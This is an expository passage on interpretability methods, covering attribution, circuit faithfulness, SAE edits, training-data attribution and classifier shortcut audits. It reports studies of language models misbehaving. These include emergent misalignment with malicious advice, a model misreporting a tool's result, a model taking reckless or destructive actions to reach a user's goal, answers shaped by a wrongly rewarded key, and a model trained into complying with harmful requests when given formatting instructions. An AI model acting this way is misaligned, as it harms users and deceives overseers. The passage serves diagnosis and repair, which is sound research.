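- δ, the estimated rise in L if the analyst mean-ablates the direction

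The term (a − ā)·d measures how far the activation lies beyond the average along d, and mean ablation moves it back by that amount. The term g·d is the slope of the loss along d. The estimated change in loss is the product of these two terms, with a minus sign because ablation moves the activation back toward the average.

Suppose g·d = −0.4 and (a − ā)·d = 3. Then δ = −(−0.4)(3) = 1.2, so removing the direction's excess over the average would raise the loss by about 1.2. This would multiply the completion's probability by e^(−1.2), or about 0.3. A probability of 50% would fall to about 15%, so the direction supported the completion.

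If the activation were at its average along d, δ would be zero however steep the slope. The direction could have affected the completion but didn't. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend the gradient alone for finding directions to steer with, and attribution for finding what caused a completion. They suggest computing attribution on completions the model wrote itself, and use steering as a separate check. To focus on the fault, they also subtract the attributions for a normal completion from those for a faulty one.

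The formula assumes that the slope is constant from a to the baseline. Suppose a score is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) of one activation x, with x = 5 and a baseline of 0. Ablation would lower the score from 0.993 to 0.5, a drop of 0.493. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 5, with a slope of about 0.0066, so the estimated drop is only 0.033, and an analyst relying on it would dismiss an activation that accounts for half the score.

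Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points on the straight line between the baseline and the actual activation. Here, the average slope at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 0.074, and multiplying it by the distance of 5 gives an estimated drop of 0.37. With fifty points, the estimate is 0.48. Each point requires one gradient computation.

Guo and colleagues checked single-gradient estimates against real edits in four language models. When ablating a feature had any effect, the estimate correctly predicted the sign of that effect in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe were right in only 17–35%, partly because the probe read only the last token and so predicted no effect for features that were active earlier. In one example, which the researchers chose after seeing the overall results, a model gave "Turkish" a 34.9% chance of completing "In Turkey, people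 commonly speak". As the gradient estimates predicted, removing the feature that a statistical ranking put first barely changed this figure, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%.

Attribution estimates of steering effects were almost exact for small steps and usually still had the right sign when the step matched the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most were wrong by more than half. An analyst can therefore use attribution to choose which features to test, but should measure the effects of strong edits by running them.

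### Finding a circuit

One component rarely produces a behaviour alone, so circuit discovery looks for the set of components and connections that together produce it. When a transformer is represented as a graph, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects one node's output to a later node's input. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure with four main steps.

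1. **Write paired prompts.** A standard clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted version keeps the sentence but uses three different names, so it has no right answer. The two must have the same number of tokens, because the method compares them position by position. The analyst also chooses a metric m, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".
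2. **Score the edges.** For an edge from node u to node v, the score is (x_u − x′_u) · ∂m/∂x_v. The first factor is the difference between u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the second is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. As before, this multiplies a change by a slope. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.
3. **Apply a cut-off.** The analyst keeps the edges with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, or adds up scores to keep whole nodes.
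4. **Measure faithfulness.** The analyst runs the clean prompt with everything outside the circuit disabled and computes F = (m_circuit − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt). If the metric is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 3 for the circuit, F is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour on this metric, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run. F can also go above 1 or below 0.

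The scores in step 2 can be wrong for the same reason as any linear estimate. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with brackets, found that such approximations didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits, so the researchers had to patch components directly. Another method, ACDC, avoids the approximation by removing edges one at a time and keeping each removal if the metric stays within a tolerance. However, Seth and colleagues needed 55 minutes to run and evaluate it on the small model GPT-2, compared with about one minute for the gradient method.

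A high patching score means less when the cut-off keeps more of the network in the circuit. For the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, Seth and colleagues found a circuit with a perfect patching score, but it contained 371 of the model's 528 nodes (70%). A random circuit of the same size is a useful comparison. The Llama circuit did 7.2 times as well as a random one, whereas a circuit for the same task in Gemma-2-2B, also with a perfect patching score, did only 1.2 times as well.

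Faithful circuits can differ in which components they rank as important. On GPT-2, one discovery method found a circuit that scored 0.89 under patching and 1.00 under ablation. Of its 15 highest-ranked components, 12 were MLP blocks and none were among the attention heads that researchers had earlier identified by hand. Circuits can also vary from one input to another.

### Why the same circuit can get different scores

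Step 4 does not specify how to disable the rest of the network. Seth and colleagues used the same formula for F with two methods. One patches the components outside the circuit towards their values on the corrupted prompt, and the other sets them to zero.

| Model | Task | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Choosing the right name | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Choosing the right name | 1.00 | 0.80 |
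| Gemma-2-2B | Choosing the right name | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Refusing harmful requests | 0.85 | −2.61 |

With patching, the rest of the network still supplies whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the grammar of the sentence and the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply what differs. Zero ablation removes the shared information too, so the circuit has to produce the behaviour alone. The refusal circuit failed badly at this. On harmful requests, the stripped-down model favoured complying more strongly than the full model does on harmless ones. Someone who saw only the patching score would think the circuit contained most of what refusal requires.

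Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the ablation method is part of the task's definition. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the correct circuit under that method doesn't need the edge. Under zero ablation, which destroys the information, the correct circuit must include it.

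Smaller choices of method also affect the result. The researchers who mapped the name circuit in GPT-2 reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues disabled edges instead of whole nodes, the median was well over 100%. The order of averaging matters too. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging the differences first and then dividing gives 111%, while dividing for each prompt first (100% and 200%) and then averaging gives 150%.

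A circuit can also depend on which pairs of prompts are used. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) found a circuit with only 0.43% of a model's edges and a faithfulness of 0.95 under patching between paired prompts. The circuit did poorly under zero and mean ablation. The researchers expected this, because those methods can push activations far outside their normal range, but the result limits the claim to the contrast between the paired prompts. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the pairs, the replacement values, the units and the metric. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that editing the circuit will repair a fault.

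### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues define separate scores for the different meanings of terms such as "responsible for". Let M be the model's average performance on a behaviour, and S the feature or set of components being tested.

- **Necessity** is 1 − M(without S) / M(full model), the share of performance that disappears when the analyst ablates S.
- **Sufficiency** is M(only S) / M(full model), the share that remains when the analyst ablates everything except S.
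- **Specificity** is the size of the effect of ablating S on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of the sizes of its effects on the target and on a set of other behaviours.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions on some task correctly, 60% when a feature is removed, and 8% when only that feature is kept. The feature's necessity is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25 and its sufficiency is 8/80 = 0.1. If removing it also lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on one unrelated task and 15 on another, its specificity is 20 / (20 + 5 + 15) = 0.5.

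If the questions have yes-or-no answers, guessing gets 50% of them right, so even a model that has completely lost the ability would show a necessity score of only about 0.38. Specificity depends on which other tasks the analyst includes. Leaving out the second unrelated task would raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating the same number of random components for comparison, since removing enough components of any kind damages the model.

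A component can be sufficient to produce an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a total is above zero. The total starts at −2, and each of two components adds 3 when the input contains a certain cue. With the cue, the total is 4, and removing either component leaves 1, so the answer is still "yes" and neither component is necessary. Without the cue, the total is −2, and copying in either component's value from the run with the cue raises it to 1. This changes the answer to "yes", so either component is sufficient.

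*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised network, the effect of patching a component and the effect of removing it depend on different quantities, and neither limits the other. Barez and colleagues say that redundancy is common in language models, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. An auditor should therefore not conclude that a component is uninvolved in a behaviour just because the behaviour survives its removal.

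One way to look for backup routes is to remove the whole circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Arora and colleagues call this test completeness. They use a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every component mean-ablated. Removing a complete circuit should give a score of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour.

### Editing a feature without losing the rest

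Ablating or steering an SAE feature raises another problem, because an SAE's reconstruction is usually imperfect. As before, h is the original activation, z is its code, and b + Dz is the reconstruction. If an analyst changes the code to z′, perhaps by setting one feature to zero, and replaces h with b + Dz′, this also removes the SAE's error, e = h − (b + Dz), which is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Any change in the output could then be due to the edit or the missing error.

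Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This changes the activation only by the difference between the two codes. For example, the toy SAE from the previous section has b = (1, 1) and keeps only the strongest feature. For an activation of (4, 4), that feature is "question about medicine", with direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 4.2. The reconstruction is (3.52, 4.36), so the error is (0.48, −0.36).

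| Change to the code | Result with b + Dz′ | Result with h + D(z′ − z) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.52, 4.36) | (4, 4) |
| Set the feature to zero | (1, 1) | (1.48, 0.64) |

Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction changes it even when the analyst edits nothing, and this change can easily be larger than the effect under study. In the truth-probe experiment, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations, which implies an error of roughly 45% of the activation's length. Ablating the shared features removed only 5.7%. Tiwari and colleagues subtracted the features directly from the activation, which preserved the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. A full replacement could have obscured the effect of the ablation.

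Neither edit guarantees that the network would ever produce the new activation, or that the output changed through the network's usual mechanism. In an example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, the activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 on A and 0 on B. The first number doesn't affect the output, the second is always zero in normal use, and the third causes the difference between the two outputs.

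Now suppose an analyst patches from A into B along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as on input A. This result is misleading because the patch didn't change the third number, which is the real cause. Instead, it moved information from the number that the network ignores into the one that is normally inactive. Patching the three numbers separately reveals the mistake, since only the third changes the output.

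## Debugging unwanted behaviour in language models

As the misleading patch in the last example showed, an intervention can change a network's output without involving the mechanism that normally produces it. One successful intervention is therefore not enough to explain why a language model misbehaves, and it may not help anyone fix the problem. A complete investigation has six steps:

1. **Reproduce the fault.** Collect prompts that trigger it, sample many answers and grade them. Do the same with a comparison model that should not have the fault.
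2. **Rank internal candidates.** Use a cheap measurement to reduce thousands or millions of features to a shortlist.
3. **Test them by intervention.** Steer or ablate each candidate and grade the new answers.
4. **Trace the fault to its training.** Find the examples or rewards that taught the behaviour.
5. **Repair it.** Correct the data, train the model further or edit its activations.
6. **Retest.** Grade answers to new prompts, and check whether the repair has damaged anything else.

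### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI's researchers applied much of this sequence to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow subject starts giving malicious answers about others. In one example from *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), they trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

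Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on about 6,000 bad answers in each of nine subjects, including health, law and coding. They gave each model 44 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4o flag answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models fine-tuned on correct answers did not become misaligned, so the misalignment came from the bad answers and not from fine-tuning itself.

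To rank candidates, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They measured each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and picked the ten features with the most control over misalignment.

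The most powerful of the ten features is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original model towards it raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

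The size of a feature's increase was a poor guide to its effect. None of the nine features that increased most were on the final list. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth, and the other nine on the list ranked between 31st and 573rd.

The toxic persona feature also doesn't account for all of the misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues graded several kinds of misbehaviour separately, steering with this feature produced illegal recommendations 54% of the time but no factual errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire produced illegal recommendations 43% of the time and factual errors 22% of the time. The models fine-tuned on bad advice gave factually wrong answers 61% to 92% of the time, so something else must explain most of those errors. None of the ten features reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model.

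The feature worked better as a warning sign. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned and aligned models that the researchers examined. Activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the 44 prompts didn't reveal misalignment until that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% for misalignment on the same prompts but had become more deceptive in other ways.

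Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment from 17.7% to 0.1%, and retraining it on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Although the health advice removed most of the misalignment, it left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. Neither repair used the toxic persona feature, so a developer who knew that the model was misaligned could have done the same without examining its internals.

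Ranking features by how much their activation increases also misses those that fine-tuning suppresses. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen the most. The feature that fell most normally activates on instructional text, and in chats it activates most strongly on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Steering towards this "assistant persona" feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model and kept incoherent answers below 1%. The other features that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent.

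Steering towards many of these suppressed features could correct a misaligned model, but steering away from them did little to make the original model misaligned. Steering with the toxic and sarcastic features could do both. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic and sarcastic features as drivers of misalignment and the suppressed ones as protective. But steering towards the assistant persona makes answers clear, neutral and practical, which might override many kinds of strange behaviour whatever their cause. Correcting a model this way is therefore weak evidence that losing the persona caused the misalignment.

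### Comparing a bad answer with a good one

Comparing models requires a closely related model without the fault, and the features that change most between the two may not be the ones that cause it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid both problems by ranking features within a single model that misbehaves only some of the time. They sample its answers to one prompt until they have a bad answer and a good one. For each feature, they compute the attribution (the estimated rise in loss from ablating it) on both answers, then subtract the good answer's attribution from the bad answer's.

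Suppose the earlier worked example, with an activation 3 above average and an attribution of 1.2, was for the bad answer. The activation is the same for the good answer, because the method measures it on the prompt that both answers share, but the slope of the loss can differ. If the slope for the good answer is 0.1, its attribution is −(0.1)(3) = −0.3. Ablating the direction would make the good answer slightly more likely. The difference is

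1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5

so ablation would reduce the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5.

A feature that supports both answers equally gets a difference of zero, even if its attribution for each is large. This removes features that only represent the topic or keep the text grammatical. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the differences over all the tokens in the prompt and many pairs, which reduces the influence of any one wording. Because they measure activations only on the prompt, the method can miss a feature that becomes active while the model writes its answer.

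The researchers tested this method on two faulty models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected 35 pairs of answers from the first and 148 from the second. For each model, they selected the 100 features with the largest attribution differences and, for comparison, the 100 whose activation differed most between the faulty model and a separate aligned one.

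The researchers tested every shortlisted feature by steering, suppressing it in the faulty model to see whether the fault became rarer and strengthening it in the aligned model to see whether the fault appeared. GPT-5 graded the misaligned model's answers. For both faults, the attribution shortlist contained more features that could increase or reduce the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Many of the shortlist's top features for the misaligned model also had recognisable links to the fault. The words closest to their directions included "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

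That is good evidence for using attribution to choose what to test, at least for faults that appear in only some answers. If a model gives the bad answer every time, it has no good answer of its own to compare with the bad one.

### One feature behind two faults

The same feature came first in both attribution rankings. It was also the strongest feature for steering an aligned model towards either fault, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "revolt", and steering with it makes answers aggressive and extreme. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature and said the overlap deserved more attention.

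The feature could be a shared cause of malice and overenthusiastic agreement, since both models might tend towards provocative answers that can take either form. Alternatively, its effect could be non-specific. Strong steering might make almost any answer more extreme, and a grader might count an extreme answer as whichever fault it has been told to look for.

The attribution results support a shared cause, because they concern answers that the models gave without any steering. But they are only estimates, and they can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. If the bad answer in nearly every pair is also the more dramatic one, a feature that represents drama will rank as highly as one that represents harm. The neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male" has the same problem. The researchers also compared the steering effects with those of random features, but this test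 is easy to pass, since few random features would make text extreme.

The most direct test would be to mean-ablate the provocative feature in both faulty models, since steering can add far more than the feature normally contributes. If both faults became much rarer, the feature would be a shared cause. If neither did, the steering results would seem to reflect a non-specific effect, although other pathways could also compensate for the ablation and hide a real contribution.

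A different test would show what the feature represents. An investigator could write pairs of answers in which harm and drama don't go together, such as a calm answer that recommends fraud and an indignant one that recommends calling the police. If the feature supports the indignant answer, it probably represents tone. It could still be a shared cause, but suppressing it might also spoil responses to harmless requests, such as a request for a rousing speech.

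Grading many behaviours under steering, as Wang and colleagues did, would also help. Steering that simply disrupted the model would probably have caused factual errors as well as illegal recommendations, so the toxic persona feature appears to have a more specific effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a similar breakdown for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. Suppressing this direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random directions had much smaller effects. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (standing instructions to the model). In separate tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed close to zero.

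### Diagnosing faults in a new model

OpenAI's researchers created emergent misalignment deliberately, so they knew which data had caused it. A developer who discovers a fault in a new model usually has to work backwards from the behaviour to its cause. Anthropic found in testing that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the output of a software tool. In one test, researchers rigged the tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

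The initial analysis found active SAE features related to bugs and deception, which suggested that the model might be intentionally deceiving the user. The researchers then computed an attribution graph, which uses gradients to trace how features influence one another and the output. In the graph, an "ends in 92" feature active on the tool's output competed with an "ends in 91" feature from the user's question, where the model had computed the answer before calling the tool. The earlier computation had the stronger influence on the answer.

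In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found references to deception at the misreported answer but not at the tokens before it. They concluded from this timing that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The deception features were real measurements, but they probably described the result of the fault rather than its cause. Training against deliberate lying might therefore do little for a model that relies too heavily on its own earlier calculation.

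Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool made of two models. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Researchers train them together to make the rebuilt activation match the original as closely as possible. The descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm them by other means.

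The same tool helped to trace another fault to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in a different language to messages written entirely in English. One user, awake at 3 a.m. and drinking vodka, got a reply in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, which suggests that the word was not the cue. In transcripts with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the model also represented the language long before using it.

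Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. They later found such examples, which makes the diagnosis much more convincing. Confirming it would require retraining the model without those examples and counting how often it still switched languages.

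In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out during training that the area of a triangle was 24, but kept writing 48 because the training process had mistakenly rewarded that answer. Anthropic traced the "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The measurement supported an explanation that checking the answer key could also have provided.

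A measurement can sometimes narrow down the explanation for a behaviour without identifying its cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its internal activity indicates that it represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. A developer therefore has little reason to expect that teaching the model which actions are forbidden would solve the problem.

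### Correcting the training data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026, traced a fault in the open model OLMo 2 7B and measured how well a repair worked. The model refused certain harmful requests until its developers trained it on preference data, which consists of prompts with one accepted and one rejected answer. Afterwards, it complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, but still refused without one. The researchers reproduced the fault with 120 prompts from real chat logs, sampling 100 answers to each.

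They then looked for the preference pairs that had taught the model this fault. For 150 other harmful requests, they ran the later model's harmful answer and the earlier model's refusal through the earlier model and recorded the average activations for each. They subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's and averaged the differences across requests to get one direction. Steering the earlier model along this direction made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction, which closely matches the original fault.

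Next, they computed a similar difference for each of the 378,000 preference pairs by subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the harmful direction. The similarity is 1 if a pair pushes the model in exactly that direction and −1 if it pushes the opposite way. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused.

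Finally, they changed the data, repeated the preference training and tested the new models on the 120 prompts.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | no loss in maths or instruction following, and no increase in needless refusals |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | small loss in maths |
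| Remove all data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% | no loss in maths |

Swapping the answers in a pair probably had a larger effect than removing the pair because it reverses the sign of the pair's difference. The swapped pair then pushes the model away from the fault, whereas removing the pair only stops it from pushing the model towards the fault.

When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, their ranking worked better than those by a language model or a gradient-based method, but both of those methods did better with the smallest removals. Scoring the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To find suitable requests, the researchers generated 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers per prompt from each of the two models, both with and without the formatting instructions,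 for a total of about 3.2 million answers.

Removing training data does not fix every unwanted behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that emerged, including a liberal slant, heavy use of bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with probes, other activation methods, gradients or a language model, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. With few exceptions, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such wording less often. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training data also did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

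Refusal was the clear exception. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced it, and adding such examples to a training set of only coding problems brought it back. Goodfire also studied a change in when a model refuses, so Goodfire's success may not extend to other behaviours. Rosser and Lee used a low-compute form of fine-tuning on about 1% of the full dataset, so full training might give different results.

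The rankings did help in a separate test. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the 6,000 examples that a probe ranked highest reduced this to 2.7%, compared with 13.9% for random removal. A language model that read the examples did better, catching 97% of the bad ones and reducing misalignment to zero. When the harm is plain from the text, the only advantage of an internal measurement may be that it costs less.

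Rosser and Lee suspect that the other behaviours were hard to remove because the model hadn't learned them from fine-tuning. The partly trained model may already have learned a typical assistant's habits, which any chat-like data could bring out together. In support of this, training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems also produced the liberal slant and several of the other behaviours. If they are right, the fine-tuning data may contain no small set of responsible examples for any ranking to identify.

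*Concept Influence* (2026) used concept directions to choose which training examples to keep. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a public set of assistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38% to 67%, but increased harmful outputs by about 2%. Training on only the "safest" 5% of the data, as ranked by a simple vector method, produced a model that matched the capability of one trained on the full dataset and scored substantially lower for "evil" answers. A developer may therefore be able to discard most of a fine-tuning set without identifying which examples caused the harm.

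## Finding shortcuts in image, audio and text classifiers

Shortcuts are harder to notice than the plainly bad answers from the language models in the last section, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut answers correctly as long as the cue and the right label appear together. Developers usually test a classifier on examples held back from the same collection as the training data, where the cue works just as well. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such a model could do well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and fail at a hospital with only one scanner.

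In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained a sound classifier to recognise liquids, using liquid clips in which a woman was also speaking. Its recall was 0.85 on new clips of the same kind, but 0.58 on liquid clips without the speech. This recall averages the share of liquid clips the classifier recognised and the share of other clips it correctly rejected, so guessing would score about 0.5.

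Comparing the two test sets exposes the shortcut, but only someone who already suspected that the classifier relied on speech would build the second one. Concept-level measurements can raise that suspicion because they describe in everyday terms, such as "speech" or "ruler", what a classifier responds to. A person who knows the task can then pick out the terms that are irrelevant to it.

### Scoring neurons against lists of concepts

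SemanticLens, a tool for image models, does this for every neuron in a layer. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, rely on CLIP, a type of model that turns both images and text into vectors, so that a photograph of a palm tree ends up close to the words "palm tree". The audit has four steps:

1. **Collect examples.** For each neuron, take the 30 images that activate it most, and crop away the parts that contributed almost nothing to the activation.
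2. **Average them.** Convert each crop into a CLIP vector and take the mean, ϑ.
3. **Compare the average with two lists.** Write down concepts that are valid for the task and concepts that would be spurious, and convert them into CLIP vectors too. The neuron's valid score is the largest value of s(v, ϑ) − s(∅, ϑ) over all valid concepts v, where s is cosine similarity and ∅ is the vector for an empty description. The spurious score uses the other list.
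4. **Weight by relevance.** Trace the classifier's predictions backwards through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to them.

Suppose a neuron's average has a similarity of 0.29 to "palm tree", 0.20 to "curved horns" and 0.22 to the empty description. Its spurious score is 0.07 and its valid score is −0.02. If the neuron also contributes heavily when the classifier recognises oxen, the auditor has found a possible shortcut.

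Dreyer and colleagues found such neurons in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some neurons that mattered for "ox" matched nothing on their original list of labels. When the researchers looked at the images, they found that these neurons responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. The lists therefore don't have to be complete, as long as someone inspects the relevant neurons that match neither of them. The inspection can still go wrong. The article describes neuron 179 of one layer as representing long-furred animals on grass in one passage and an Indian person in another. This may be a numbering slip, or the neuron could have two plausible readings.

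To see whether these cues affected the answer, the researchers generated images that contained the cues but no ox, and measured how well the classifier's "ox" score separated these images from real photographs of oxen. With a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person alone, the AUROC was above 0.98, so a single cue rarely misled the classifier. With all three together, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the images. A second classifier had no relevant palm-tree neurons and, as the neuron scores had predicted, adding palm trees to the generated scenes affected it much less.

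Dreyer and colleagues examined 26 other ImageNet classes and found that the classifier used at least some spurious or background concepts for every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". The ox results suggest caution about that finding, because a cue can have a relevant neuron and still have little effect by itself, so each cue still needs testing.

The same researchers audited a classifier that separates melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They took their valid concepts from dermatologists' rule for assessing lesions, which covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and changes over time. Their spurious concepts were features that earlier work had found in the photographs, including hair, plasters, rulers and reddened skin. The classifier had learned several valid signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, but it also treated red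 skin and blue plasters as strong evidence against melanoma, and rulers as slight evidence for it. It could therefore miss a melanoma that had a blue plaster next to it.

### Looking for an unknown shortcut

The melanoma audit started from a list of known artefacts. Adebayo and colleagues had asked earlier whether explanations help people who don't know what the shortcut is. They planted one of three artefacts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. A model counted as relying on the artefact if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For the clean comparison models, the figure had to be below 10%.

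The researchers tested three types of explanation. Heat maps mark the pixels that influenced a prediction. TCAV, a concept activation method, measures how much a class depends on concepts that the user supplies. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. These methods could confirm that a model relied on a visible artefact when people knew about it and chose suitable images, but none of them reliably detected an unknown artefact. Blur was the hardest case, and heat maps and TCAV performed poorly on it even when the researchers tested for it directly.

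Heat maps also raised false alarms. The researchers compared each heat map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A similarity score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. The table gives the results for the simplest heat-map method.

| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
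| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The method highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and even more strongly on dog photographs. A bright patch over the tag was therefore very weak evidence that the model used it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4. With any of the three kinds of explanation, it was 3 among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts. But training-point rankings also produced a median of 3 for the clean model, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the model with a shortcut, giving it a median rating of 2.

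Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of the shortcut even if people can't see it. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether the model being explained had the shortcut. The divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, and a score of 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information about the shortcut.

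Every method scored above 0.5. On one set of simple shapes, heat maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the artefact. On another set, they scored at least 0.99, even though people could see nothing suspicious in many of the maps. The second classifier was almost as accurate on images that had no artefact and came from a class the shortcut didn't involve. A perfect heat map would not reveal the shortcut for these images, because both models should be relying on the shape. The shortcut had apparently changed how the models processed unrelated images.

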